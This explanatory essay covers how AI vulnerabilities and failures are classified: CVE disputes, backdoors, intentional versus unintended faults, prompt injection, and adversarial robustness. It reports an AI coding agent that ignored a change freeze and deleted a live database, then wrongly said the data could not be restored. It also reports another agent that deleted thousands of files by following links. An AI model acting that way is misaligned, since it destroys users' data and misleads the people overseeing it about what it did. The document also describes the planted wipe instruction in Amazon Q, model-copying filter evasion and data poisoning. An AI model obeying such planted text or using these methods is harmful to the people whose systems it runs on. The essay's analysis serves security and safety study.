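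Some models are easier to fool than others. For instance, the sign-hiding attacks that Wang and colleagues tried on commercial cars mostly had no effect. All models may be susceptible to adversarial examples, but a particular, repeatable way of fooling one product is a fact about that product that its users could act on.

Cattell and colleagues describe ProofPudding, a 2019 case involving Proofpoint's e-mail protection, as the first CVE identifier for an issue caused by a machine-learning model. An attacker could collect the system's scores for many messages, train a copy of the model on them and use the copy to write messages that would get through. The remedy was to give out less information, which is the kind of application change NVIDIA recommends. In the same year, the security company Skylight Cyber found a way past Cylance's malware detector. The CERT coordination centre published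 a vulnerability note about the bypass, but the bypass received no CVE.

The rules also forbid authorities to decide whether to assign an identifier based only on the type of technology, and they name AI as an example. Authorities therefore can't refuse an identifier just because the flaw is in a model. NVIDIA offers other reasons for refusing, but they support a narrower conclusion than the one in its title. Bias without a security impact falls outside the CVE definition. For adversarial examples, the dispute is mostly about which component should get the identifier, because NVIDIA accepts that an application that leaves its model exposed can have an exploitable weakness.

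### The exception for planted backdoors

NVIDIA makes one exception, for a model that an attacker has backdoored by poisoning its training data. The resulting file may warrant a CVE, although NVIDIA thinks supply-chain checks often handle such cases better. The CVE rules also allow, but do not require, authorities to treat a product as having a vulnerability if someone has modified it to become malicious.

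The exception is hard to reconcile with the claim that a model working as designed has no vulnerability. A backdoored model also applies its parameters exactly as trained. If that means a model that misreads an altered sign has no vulnerability, then a backdoored model should have none either. The backdoored file differs in that users can identify it and stop using it, which is the subject of NVIDIA's second question.

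That reason does not depend on an attacker. Suppose an annotation company accidentally labels stop signs as speed limit signs in every training picture where the stop sign has a certain shop's sticker on it. The trained classifier then misreads any stop sign with that sticker. In effect, it has a backdoor that nobody planted, and anyone who learns about the sticker can use it. Users of this classifier need the same warning as users of a sabotaged one, and in both cases they should replace it.

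NVIDIA's exception covers only the sabotaged file. How a backdoor got there matters to an investigator, who may need to look for a culprit and for other files from the same source, but it matters much less to a user who wants to know whether a model is safe to run. The CVE definition requires that a weakness be exploitable but doesn't require that someone created it on purpose, so the accidental backdoor seems to qualify too.

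### Is AVID's definition too broad?

NVIDIA wants to keep failures out of a catalogue of vulnerabilities. In *What Is an AI Vulnerability, and Why Should We Care?*, Tuovinen and Halunen examined AVID, a catalogue that had included them. They criticised its original definition as very broad, citing a record about the failure of OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT to follow users' restrictions on wording, which seemed to them only tenuously relevant to security. They also objected to a record about a faked video of the president of Ukraine, arguing that this was an ethically questionable use of AI but that the AI had not failed at anything. AVID also did not follow its own distinction between vulnerabilities and reports, since the ChatGPT record appeared identically under both.

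Tuovinen and Halunen qualify their complaint about breadth. Whether an adversary can exploit a failure depends on how people use the system, and a general-purpose chatbot has so many uses that it would be rash to call any failure harmless to security. They conclude that a search for AI vulnerabilities achieves little unless it takes into account how people use the system.

The harm a language model's mistake can do depends on how the model is used, which is a problem for narrow definitions of a vulnerability as well as broad ones. The CVE programme attaches a vulnerability to a product, which works well when the product does much the same job everywhere. But a language model may write birthday poems for one customer and approve invoices for another, and a mistake that is a nuisance in the first job could allow fraud in the second. NVIDIA's preference for assigning CVEs to applications partly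 solves this problem, because an application has a more definite use than the model inside it.

Tuovinen and Halunen then applied a much stricter standard. In November 2023 they searched six incident databases for real events in which someone deliberately exploited a weakness in an AI component and caused demonstrable harm. Only six incidents met all the criteria. In one, internet trolls taught Tay, a Twitter bot that learned from its conversations, to produce hate speech. In another, fraudsters defeated the facial recognition in a Chinese tax system and obtained $77 million through false invoices. Another 27 incidents partly met the criteria, and many of those were demonstrations by people with no malicious intent. The search is now three years old, so it is weak evidence of how common such attacks are today, but it does show how much shorter a catalogue becomes when each entry must have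 an attacker and a victim.

### Trying the definitions on real cases

AVID's first vulnerability record concerns BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. According to AVID (2022), the bert-base-uncased version shows significant gender bias when it completes sentences, and so perpetuates negative stereotypes about women. Two reports support the record, one using HONEST, a measure of hurtful completions, and the other using WinoBias, a dataset that tests for stereotypes about professions. AVID filed the record under ethics, as a failure of group fairness.

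The other three cases are simpler. In the first, a chatbot told to answer in at most 50 words writes 200, much like the ChatGPT record that Tuovinen and Halunen criticised. In the second, a spam filter lets through one unwanted message. In the third, a spammer finds a way to get any message past the filter.

| Definition | Gender bias in BERT | Chatbot ignores word limit | Filter misses one message | Spammer can evade filter at will |
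|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE Program | No | No | No | Usually no |
| SP 800-30 and ISO/IEC 27005 | Doubtful | Only if it endangers information or a service | No | Yes |
| AVID | Yes | Yes, if it recurs | No, at most a report | Yes |
| Cattell and colleagues (flaw) | Depends on stated intent and scope | Depends on stated intent and scope | No | Yes |

The BERT record involves neither an attacker nor an obvious loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. Calling a biased answer incorrect information, and therefore a loss of integrity, stretches a definition made for tampering and accidents. Whether the bias is a flaw depends on what the developers said about the model. If they listed gender stereotypes as a known limitation, the bias might not count as a flaw, which seems a poor result for the people the stereotypes affect.

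AVID recorded BERT under ethics, but the way the model is used can also create an integrity problem. Suppose an employer uses it to rank job applications, and the ranking favours masculine wording. An applicant who knows this can manipulate the ranking by rewording an application, so the employer has an integrity problem as well as an unfair procedure.

An overlong answer is usually just annoying. But if another program reserves space for only 50 words and crashes when it receives 200, anyone who can provoke long answers can stop the service, causing a loss of availability. The CVE would most likely be assigned to the program that failed to check the length. NVIDIA's account of where to look for vulnerabilities fits this case well.

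Cattell and colleagues use spam filters to explain why one mistake by a model is rarely worth reporting. Users expect some errors, and even thousands of missed messages may require only an update to the training data. A report becomes valuable when it describes an easy way around the filter, because the supplier may then have to change how the system works, not just add examples. But Cattell and colleagues place errors on a spectrum, from those that must never happen even once to those that matter only across billions of data points, and would judge case by case where an error falls.

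Under the CVE rules, even the evasion method should not normally count as a vulnerability, because it only bypasses detection. One exception is when a product explicitly claims to detect a specific pattern and fails to do so. A supplier that promises to "reduce spam" is therefore less likely to be assigned a CVE than one that promises to block a named type of message. The CVE programme and Cattell and colleagues otherwise disagree about scope, but both make the result depend partly on what the supplier has promised.

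### No agreed definition yet

At the CVE programme's workshop in October 2024, board member Art Manion presented the new rules as technology-neutral and open to AI, and stressed that deciding what is a vulnerability takes judgment (CVE Program, 2024). A working group on AI then asked its members in which cases they would assign a CVE. The January 2025 *CVE Board Meeting Notes* describe the results as "surprisingly mixed" (CVE Program, 2025). The group was still clarifying basic terms, including the difference between a model and a system.

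By October 2025 the group had drafted a playbook for organisations that release products containing AI. It covered prompt injection and bugs in how software loads models. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) record the group's view that most issues arise in applications rather than in models, which is close to NVIDIA's position. The board had not decided whether to publish the playbook as a white paper or a blog post, and its members still wanted precise guidance on distinguishing vulnerabilities from weaknesses and exploits.

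According to *No CVE, No Problem*, by the security company Zafran, the group concluded early on that a prompt injection that only gets past a filter should generally not receive a CVE, while one that exposes personal data or uncovers hidden functions can. This account is second-hand, but it agrees with the programme's existing rule on bypassing detection.

In a policy published in November 2025, OpenAI (2025) uses the phrase "AI model safety vulnerabilities" for both jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's restrictions) and hallucinations (content a model makes up). It excludes both from its CVE assignments and asks people to report them elsewhere. OpenAI can thus call a hallucination a "vulnerability" even when there is no attacker and the company will not assign a CVE. It also generally does not reserve CVE identifiers for problems on its own servers, so many faults in its online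 services would have no CVE however "vulnerability" were defined.

Some of this disagreement has nothing to do with AI. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) record a dispute, discussed in January 2026, in which a vendor did not at first regard a reported issue as a vulnerability and another authority eventually published the CVE. Participants remarked that such decisions can be complex and ambiguous where the guidance does not clearly cover the situation. Under the CVE rules, an authority that is still undecided after a genuine effort should assign an identifier, so that people can at least discuss the "vulnerability-like" issue. NVIDIA's warning that CVEs for models would add noise is an argument against assigning identifiers in doubtful cases.

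The programme has since turned to the large number of software vulnerabilities that AI tools now discover, which was the topic of its July 2026 forum. The notes from the forum (CVE Program, 2026) describe backlogs, duplicate reports and exhausted staff, but do not define a vulnerability in an AI system. On the same day, RAND published a study by Alhajjar and colleagues, who called for criteria to decide how existing catalogues should classify such weaknesses.

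AVID has responded by keeping all new submissions as reports for now, because the community has not agreed on what an AI vulnerability is, Majumdar explains in *What's New in AVID*. In a 2026 overhaul, AVID narrowed its scope to general-purpose AI and added 277 reports, many of them about ordinary security bugs in AI software or about jailbreaks. It now marks older entries as dating from when its scope was broader. The BERT record is still listed as a vulnerability, though a similar finding about a new language model would be filed as a report.

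## What makes a failure intentional

Suppose a manager at the company that trained its pedestrian detector on daytime pictures learned before the launch that nobody had tested it at night, and released it anyway to meet a deadline. Whether the resulting crashes are intentional depends on what the word describes. They are unintentional if it describes the actor's aim, because the manager didn't want anyone to get hurt. They are intentional if it describes the choice that created the weakness, because the manager chose to release a detector untested at night. If it describes the outcome, the answer depends on whether the manager expected crashes.

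The catalogues use different meanings of "intentional." The 2019 taxonomy by Siva Kumar and colleagues classifies failures by an adversary's aim, while the MIT repository classifies risks by whether the outcome was expected. If the manager expected a few crashes and accepted them, the repository's coders would probably mark the risk as intentional. The 2019 taxonomy would not count the crashes as an intentional failure, because there was no adversary.

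### Malice and deliberateness

Engineers who study dependable computing separated aim from choice long before these catalogues existed. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes faults, errors and failures. A fault is a cause, such as the missing night scenes, and it can be dormant, as this one is by day. When active, it produces an error, which is a wrong state inside the system, such as the internal result "no pedestrian". A failure occurs when the error affects what the system does, as when the car drives on.

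One taxonomy sorts human-caused faults first by the person's objective. A fault is malicious if someone introduces it to harm the system or alter how it works, and non-malicious otherwise. The taxonomy then divides non-malicious faults by intent. Non-deliberate faults are mistakes, actions that the person did not intend and was not aware of. Deliberate faults are bad decisions, in which the person meant to do what they did but was wrong to do it. Developers usually make such decisions to improve performance, make a system easier to use or save money. Operators make them too, for instance when they knowingly break a procedure without realising what damage this could do. Often nobody recognises the decision as a fault until the system has failed.

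The manager's release of the detector is therefore deliberate but not malicious. The word "intentional" hides this combination, because it can mean either.

Avižienis and colleagues do not divide malicious faults by intent, because anyone who sets out to cause harm must choose to act. That is reasonable for the act but less so for its results. An attacker might slow a website down on purpose and destroy its records by accident, and the taxonomy has no way to distinguish the two outcomes.

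A further division, by capability, again applies only to non-malicious faults. It separates accidents from incompetence, because some very harmful mistakes and decisions come from people or organisations that lack the skill for their job. Avižienis and colleagues note that it may take a board of inquiry or a court to decide whether someone was incompetent. The person filling in a catalogue entry will rarely be able to judge this.

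These divisions give five kinds of human-made fault, each of which can enter a system during development or use. The table gives an invented AI example for every combination.

| Kind of fault | During development | During use |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | A saboteur deletes the night scenes from the training data | An adversary hides instructions in a web page that an agent will read |
| Non-malicious, deliberate, accidental | A developer knowingly ships a speech recogniser that nobody has tested on older users | An operator switches off an agent's confirmation step to finish an urgent job |
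| Non-malicious, deliberate, incompetent | A team with no statistical training decides to test a model on its own training data | A clinic manager with no medical training decides to use a model for adults on children |
| Non-malicious, non-deliberate, accidental | A tired annotator clicks on the wrong label | A user pastes the wrong document into a prompt |
| Non-malicious, non-deliberate, incompetent | A developer who doesn't know how to check for duplicates leaves test pictures in the training data | An untrained technician mounts a camera at the wrong angle and doesn't notice |

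In this taxonomy, "accidental" means only that the person was competent and did not want to cause harm, so it includes the decision in the second row, which the developer made knowingly. Natural causes have no row because nature has no objective. Avižienis and colleagues keep a separate class for them, but it covers only damage to hardware, such as memory corrupted by cosmic rays, so a stop sign that the wind has blown down fits it only loosely.

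A single failure can also involve two faults. Avižienis and colleagues define a vulnerability as an internal fault that enables an external fault to harm the system, and either fault can be malicious or not. When a criminal exploits a programmer's slip, only the trigger is malicious. If an ordinary user accidentally sets off a planted backdoor, the malicious fault is the backdoor itself. Neither fault is malicious in the case of the missing night scenes and the darkness. Avižienis and colleagues compare a break-in to physical interference that "exploits" a lack of shielding. An investigator therefore has to ask about intent separately for the weakness and the trigger.

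### Two definitions that are not opposites

The 2019 taxonomy uses intent as a criterion only once. It defines an intentional failure as one with an active adversary, and an unintentional failure as one with a "formally correct but completely unsafe" outcome. Because the first definition depends on who caused the failure and the second on its outcome, a failure can meet both definitions or neither.

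Suppose a tired annotator mislabels training images, so a classifier learns to read some stop signs as speed limit signs. The failure involves no adversary, so it is not intentional, but the output is incorrect, so it does not meet the definition of an unintended failure either. If "formally correct" meant only that the classifier applied its parameters, every output would qualify. A lending model that charges one group slightly too much is also hard to categorize, because its results are unfair but not "completely unsafe".

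Tay, the Twitter bot that trolls taught to produce hate speech, meets the definitions of both intentional and unintentional failure. The trolls were adversaries, and the bot learned from its conversations as its designers had planned. Siva Kumar and colleagues list the case as a poisoning attack, so in practice they treat a failure as intentional if an adversary was involved.

Avižienis and colleagues use a narrower term, specification fault, for the cause of a result that is formally correct but unacceptable. The system did what its written specification required, but the specification did not capture what the system was for, as when the robot breaks the vase. The 2019 definition of unintentional failure covers only this kind of fault, leaving out slips in labelling, coding and operation.

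Defining an unintended failure as any failure without an adversary closes this gap, but the word "unintended" can mislead. If a company programs its hiring software to reject older applicants, the definition labels the result unintended because there is no adversary, even though the company intended it.

### Safety and security

Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, define AI safety as a system's ability to avoid unintended harmful outcomes, even when its inputs, goals, training data or surroundings are uncertain. They define AI security as a system's ability to withstand intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations and to preserve confidentiality, integrity and availability. They acknowledge that others use the terms differently. The 2025 International AI Safety Report, for example, counts malicious use as a safety problem.

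Their main illustration is a message m that Alice sends to Bob over a noisy line. To let Bob detect damage, Alice adds a checksum S, a short number that anyone can compute from the message by a public rule:

S = CRC(m)

The cyclic redundancy check (CRC) is one such rule. Bob receives a possibly damaged message m′ and checks whether CRC(m′) equals S. If noise has changed the message, the two numbers will almost certainly differ.

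This check fails against Eve, a forger who can alter what travels along the line. Eve knows the rule too, so she can change the message, compute a new checksum for it and send both on to Bob. To stop her, Alice needs a message authentication code, which depends on a secret key k that only she and Bob know:

S = MAC(m, k)

Eve can still change the message, but without the key she can't compute the code that belongs to it.

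Bob would lose the same amount of money whether noise or Eve changed a payment of $100 to $900. But only Eve reacts to Alice's precautions. An engineer designing a checksum can rely on measurements of how noise usually damages messages, while one designing an authentication code has to assume that the forger has studied the method. An authentication code also detects noise, since a garbled message will not match its code.

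Neither tool helps if Alice types the wrong amount, because Bob receives exactly what she sent and every check passes. Many unintended AI failures are more like this mistake than like line noise. For example, a training set can reach the developers intact but contain no night scenes.

The distinction works well for choosing defences, but it classifies threats, not weaknesses. Lin and colleagues make this point by describing how one kind of problem leads to the other. If someone hijacks a driverless car and it crashes, a security breach has caused a safety failure. Conversely, an adversary can exploit a model's predictable bias to spread targeted disinformation.

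Their definitions have the same mismatch as the 2019 pair, because safety concerns unintended outcomes and security concerns intentional attacks. The hiring software that rejects older applicants falls under neither, since the company wants the outcome and nobody is attacking the system. The manager who knowingly released the untested detector falls under safety, along with developers who made an honest mistake.

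### Attacks with a good reason

A failure can count as an attack whether or not the attacker is in the wrong. Tuovinen and Halunen discuss people who are malicious from the operator's point of view but arguably have a legitimate reason for what they do.

One of their examples is Nightshade, a method of poisoning the training data of models that generate pictures from text. Its inventors present it as a tool for artists. Developers of these models collect pictures from the internet with programs called scrapers, and they face no consequences if their scrapers ignore an artist's request to be left out. An artist who uses Nightshade alters pictures before publishing them, so that a model trained on them learns the wrong things.

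The artist intends the altered picture to damage the system, or at least to keep scrapers away with the threat of damage. The developer intends only to gather training data. By Avižienis and colleagues' definition, the altered picture is a malicious fault because its purpose is to change how the system works. They use "malicious" to describe the aim of an act, without judging it morally.

Tuovinen and Halunen call the law on scraping a grey area and point out that artists have no duty to cooperate even if scraping is lawful. A fair objection is that the damage may also reach people who use the model but never scraped anything. Whichever side is right, a vandal would exploit the same weakness, which is that the developer trains on strangers' pictures without being able to tell which ones are sound. Pictures that a careless website has mislabelled can get in the same way.

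People who disguise their faces from surveillance raise a similar problem. Researchers have fooled face recognition with 3D-printed spectacle frames and with stickers on a hat or on the face. Tuovinen and Halunen write that confusing a system that legitimate authorities run under democratic supervision could be malicious, but that someone who is not hiding a crime can claim to be exercising a right to privacy by opting out of data collection.

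Suppose a burglar, a protester and a person who just likes the design all wear the same printed frames, and the camera misidentifies all three. The weakness and the wrong output are the same each time. The burglar and the protester are both adversaries because they mean to fool the system, even if only the burglar deserves to be prosecuted. The third person has caused an unintended failure. To count attacks, an operator would have to find out why each person wore the frames.

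### Ordinary text that an agent obeys

An agent can also follow instructions that nobody meant for it. For example, an editor might write "revise this paragraph" in the margin of a document. Later a colleague asks an agent to translate the document, and the agent revises the paragraph as well. The editor meant the note for a human reader, and the colleague wanted only a translation.

In *LLMs can be easily Confused by Instructional Distractions*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked language models to translate, proofread, rewrite or restyle texts that looked like tasks, such as mathematical problems and requests for code. Even the most advanced models they tried often failed to do what the user wanted. In *The Curse of Helpfulness*, Su, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested models on documents that each contained three harmless leftovers, such as editors' comments and scraps of text copied from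 a program's interface. A model passed only if it did the main task correctly, kept the right format and ignored all three leftovers.

The results were poor, and in Alibaba's Qwen3 family they got worse with size. Without reasoning at length first, the smallest model passed 66% of the time and the largest only 38%. Commercial models such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro generally did better, but none was fully reliable. All these models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

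Su and colleagues suggest that larger models overinterpret text and treat stray remarks as commands. As evidence, they measured how unlikely a distracted answer was under each model compared with a correct one. The ratio fell from 2.24 for the smallest Qwen3 model to 1.30 for one with 32 billion parameters. However, the distracted answers all came from the largest Qwen3 model, which weakens this evidence because larger models may assign those answers a higher probability just because they write in a similar way. The drop in pass rates doesn't depend on this measurement.

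If the note in the margin had come from an adversary, this would have been a prompt injection attack, but the weakness appears to be the same. In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) trace the success of prompt injection to the lack of any built-in separation between instructions and data in language models. They modified models so that text to be obeyed and text only to be processed have different internal representations. The modified models separated instructions from data much better and also resisted prompt injection better, even without specific safety training. That one change helped with both problems suggests they share a cause.

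*Agentic AI Security* (2025) accordingly divides prompt injection into intentional and unintentional kinds. "Unintentional" is an awkward label because the same survey describes prompt injection as the work of malicious instructions. The category is also too broad, since it includes badly worded user requests and gradual changes in an agent's behaviour over a long conversation, as well as ordinary text that the agent mistakes for a command. Separating instructions from data more effectively would not prevent failures caused by badly worded requests, because the agent is supposed to obey the user.

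### Two events in July 2025

In July 2025, two AI coding tools made news within days of each other. One had deleted data without being told to, and the other contained an instruction to delete data.

The first tool was an agent from Replit, a company that lets customers build software by describing what they want. Jason Lemkin, founder of the business-software community SaaStr, had been testing it for nine days. According to Fortune (2025), he had declared a freeze on all changes when the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. According to SaaStr, the agent had already been warned eleven times in capital letters. It then wrongly said that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin recovered it himself.

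No adversary was involved, and Lemkin intended the opposite of what happened. The agent issued the destructive commands itself, and when Lemkin questioned it, it said it had panicked and ignored orders. That confession is poor evidence of a motive, because a language model can write a plausible explanation whether or not it is accurate. The false statement about recovery may have a simpler cause. According to TechTarget, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the agent lacked access to the right internal documents.

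The weakness was in Replit's product design. Development work and live customer data shared one database, which the agent could change, and the freeze was only a request in words that the software didn't enforce. This was a deliberate, non-malicious fault if Replit's engineers had accepted the shared database for simplicity, or a mistake if they had never thought about the danger.

The second tool was Amazon's Q, a coding assistant that programmers add to their editor as an extension. A hacker got unauthorised code into its public source, and Amazon shipped that code to users in an official release. The code included a prompt with instructions for the assistant to delete the user's files and cloud resources, according to 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*. In its *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025),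 Amazon Web Services traced the breach to an access token with excessive permissions and found that a syntax error had prevented the malicious code from running, so no customer's systems changed.

The hacker meant to break in and plant the instruction, but may not have wanted anyone to lose files. The hacker told 404 Media that the aim was to expose Amazon's "security theater" and that far worse damage had been possible. In December, Fortune (2025) also reported the motive as exposure rather than a real attack. This account comes from the hacker, who had an obvious interest in seeming harmless. The motive doesn't change the classification, because the act was against Amazon's interests whatever the hacker hoped would follow. Amazon did not intend to give outsiders a way in, so the token was a non-malicious weakness with a malicious trigger.

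The unintended failure did more damage than the attack, although their causes would suggest the opposite. It wiped out a live database, while the attack deleted nothing.

The two events started from different weaknesses, so Amazon's fix, revoking and replacing the token, would not have helped Lemkin. But both events also depended on the agent's power to destroy its user's data, which Replit's main remedy addresses. Replit says the agent's sessions now connect to a separate development database, so changes made there do not directly modify live data. The same barrier would help if an adversary took control of the agent. In October 2025, AWS also acknowledged in its bulletin *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) that its coding tools could run certain commands without a person's confirmation, which left them open to prompt injection. The bulletin does not establish that the deletion planted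 in July would have run without confirmation.

Agents have continued to delete files without any attacker involved. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* ("I broke something", 2026) describes a September 2026 case involving Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A developer had told it to work on copies and leave the original files alone. But 614 folders in the test copy were pointers to the originals, and when the agent cleaned up the copy, it followed them and deleted 48,218 working files in under two minutes.

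## Sensitivity to small changes in the input

A classifier can misread a picture of a stop sign because an adversary has altered a few pixels or because of fog. Both are cases of input sensitivity, but researchers usually classify them separately. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) describes this distinction between adversarial robustness, the ability to withstand intentional manipulation of the input, and natural robustness, the ability to withstand changes that occur by themselves, such as noise. Like the 2019 taxonomy, it divides failures by intent. If both weaknesses have the same cause, a developer who makes a model harder to attack should also make it more reliable in fog.

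### Why a chosen change can be so small

The difference in size between an attack and random noise is easiest to work out for a linear classifier, which multiplies each number in the input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Let x be a picture, written as a list of d numbers, and let w be the list of weights. The classifier computes the score

s(x) = w·x + b

where w·x is the sum of the products and b is a constant. It answers "stop sign" if the score is positive and "speed limit sign" if it is negative. The margin, |s(x)|, is the distance of the score from zero.

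Suppose the classifier gets x right. A change δ shifts the score by w·δ, and to cause an error the shift must be towards zero and at least as large as the margin. Its size depends on the angle θ between δ and w:

w·δ = ‖w‖ ‖δ‖ cos θ

Here ‖w‖ and ‖δ‖ are the lengths of the two lists, meaning the square root of the sum of their squared entries. An adversary who knows the weights chooses a δ that points straight along w or straight against it. Then cos θ is 1 or −1, and the whole change goes into moving the score. The nearest error therefore lies at a distance of

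|s(x)| / ‖w‖

Most of a random change has no effect on the score. We can choose d perpendicular axes with one along w. The squared cosines of the angles between a random direction and these axes add up to 1. By symmetry, each averages 1/d, so the cosine of the angle θ between the random direction and w is typically about 1/√d in size. Noise must therefore be about √d times as long as the adversary's change to move the score as far, and half the time it moves the score away from zero.

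A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has three numbers per pixel, so the total, d, is 150,528, and √d is about 388. Suppose every weight is 1 or −1 and every number in the picture changes by one unit. An adversary who picks the direction of each change can make them all push the score the same way, moving it by 150,528. If each direction is chosen independently at random, most of the changes cancel out, and the score typically moves by about 388.

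Noise can also cause an error only occasionally, which makes the comparison a little less extreme. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, considered Gaussian noise, which disturbs each number independently, usually by a little and rarely by a lot. If the noise has standard deviation σ and a linear classifier gets a share μ of the noisy pictures wrong, the nearest error is at distance

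−σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹(μ) is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability μ. Take pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, for which d is 3,072, with σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%. The nearest error is then only 0.23 from the clean picture, while the noise typically has a length of 5.54, about 24 times as much. The factor is 24 instead of √3,072, or 55, because only the unluckiest 1% of the noise has to cause an error.

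In a deep network, the boundary between two answers is curved. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that the factor of √d still holds approximately if the boundaries between pairs of classes curve only slightly. They also found that an adversary who can combine only m randomly selected directions needs a change about √(d/m) times as long as the shortest possible one, so if m is 1% of d, the factor is only 10. In one demonstration, they fooled a network by adding to a picture a combination of copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" that were too faint to see.

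Fawzi and colleagues tested their formula on four image classifiers, using 1,000 pictures for each and between a quarter and a hundredth of all directions. The average ratios they measured were within 10% of the prediction. Franceschi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, reported that similar formulas for other kinds of noise were also accurate for deep networks. These networks are old, but the same geometry applies to any classifier with many inputs and fairly flat boundaries.

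### Attacks and noise as one defect

Ford and colleagues argued that attacks and noise expose the same errors. For most test pictures, the nearest adversarial example they could find was about as far away as the linear formula predicted from the error rate in noise. They also used a theorem that applies to classifiers of any shape. If the model misclassifies a share μ of the noisy pictures, and μ is below one half, then at least half of the noisy pictures lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. A model that makes mistakes in noise must therefore have adversarial examples near noisy pictures. The evidence for clean pictures is only experimental.

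Training experiments by Ford and colleagues partly supported the argument. They compared training on noisy pictures with adversarial training, in which developers attack the model while it is learning and teach it the right answers for the altered pictures. Both methods raised average accuracy on a benchmark of corruptions such as blur, and training on noise also gave some protection against attacks. Ford and colleagues also examined several published defences that other researchers had since broken, and none of these had improved accuracy on noisy pictures either.

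But both training methods made the models less accurate in fog and at altered contrast. At the most severe contrast setting, an adversarially trained model was 55.3% accurate, compared with 85.7% for an ordinary one. A classifier of handwritten digits also became better at resisting small attacks but no better at handling noise.

An even smaller change did more damage than the contrast setting, with no attack involved. One of the classifiers was 57% accurate on pictures with severe noise but only 10% accurate on versions saved as JPEG files, the usual compressed format for photographs. People could hardly see the difference. The classifier recognised a space shuttle in one picture with 99% confidence, but after compression it mistook the shuttle for a submarine.

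Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, explained attacks differently. Training data contain faint patterns that people can't see but that help predict the right label. A classifier learns them because training rewards anything that improves accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues call these patterns non-robust features because an adversary can reverse them with a tiny change to the input.

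To test this, they altered each training picture very slightly so that an existing classifier mistook it for another class, then labeled it as that class. A picture that obviously showed a dog might be labeled "cat". They trained a new classifier on these pictures and tested it on ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, a collection with ten classes, it was right 63.3% of the time when they chose the new classes at random, and 43.7% of the time when they gave every picture of a class the same wrong label, which made the pictures' visible contents systematically misleading. Guessing would have scored 10%, so the faint patterns must contain real information about the classes.

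However, this doesn't show that the same patterns cause failures in fog. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) points out that a feature can be extremely sensitive to tiny, deliberately chosen changes without being fragile under other changes, such as blur. Ilyas and colleagues also accept that some adversarial examples may have other causes. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these examples "adversarial bugs" and describes them as blind spots of one set of trained parameters. The difference matters for the dispute over CVEs because a blind spot in one model is specific enough for an identifier to be useful, whereas a pattern in widely used data may affect every model trained on it.

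Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, compared ordinary and adversarial errors in a controlled image task. Ordinary errors were mostly close to the true boundary between classes, on pictures that people also found harder. Adversarial errors occurred almost everywhere and were often obvious mistakes. Allowing only changes that kept the pictures realistic reduced adversarial errors by 90%, and those that remained resembled ordinary ones. Training on noise had a similar effect, which suggests that Ford and colleagues were right about some adversarial examples but not most.

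### Whether robustness transfers

If there is only one defect, a model that copes better with one sort of change should cope better with others. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, looked for such transfer in 204 models that classify pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A more accurate model usually does better on every test, so they first removed this advantage. They defined a model's effective robustness as

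ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

where acc₁ is its accuracy on the standard test, acc₂ is its accuracy on the changed test, and β(acc₁) is the accuracy on the changed test that one would expect from its standard score. Only the excess counts.

They then compared robustness to artificial changes with robustness on ImageNetV2, a newer set of photographs that reproduces the original test. The correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, was 0.24 for corruptions and −0.05 for attacks. This is strong evidence that tests with artificial changes poorly predict performance on new photographs. It is weaker evidence against Ford and colleagues' claim that attacks and noise are linked, because both are artificial.

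Robustness did transfer in one case, where adversarially trained models were more consistent across neighbouring video frames. Their effective robustness averaged 6.7 percentage points on one dataset and 4.9 on another. But adversarial training lowered their ordinary accuracy so much that, on average, they still got more of these frames wrong than comparable models without it. Only training on much more data helped with several kinds of natural change, and it didn't help much. On ImageNetV2, the best such model reduced the accuracy loss from 8.6 to 7.5 points.

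Later studies have also found mixed results, and *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) suggests one reason. In a group of models similar to those in earlier work, the correlation between robustness to attacks and robustness to corruptions was 0.65. Across a much broader collection of models, the correlation was not significant (p = 0.84, meaning that chance alone would produce a result at least this strong 84% of the time). Similar models may improve together for reasons that don't apply to models in general, so a study's result depends on which models it includes.

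Results for models that handle both pictures and text are also mixed. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) presents examples in which models hardened against attacks gave more reliable answers than other models, both under attack and on corrupted pictures. But *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) found a hardened version of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, less robust than the ordinary version on naturally difficult pictures. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) follows earlier work in which adversarial training made models worse at handling distribution shift, but found exceptions when the permitted changes were small.

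Training against attacks seems to help with noise more than training on noise helps with attacks. The benefit of attack training against noise is plausible but uncertain. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) described the evidence for it as anecdotal in *PRBench* and built a benchmark to test the effect. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) cites a 2021 finding that training on random changes helped against such changes but left a model with almost no resistance to the worst ones. The linear example shows why one would expect this, since noise hardly ever produces the change an adversary would choose.

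A developer who tests only against attacks can miss serious unintended failures. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) found that models for images and text are highly sensitive to resizing and ordinary spatial changes, and that these harmless-looking changes can cause most of the worst results. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) tests models against 12 kinds of attack and 11 kinds of ordinary disturbance.

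### Rewording a question

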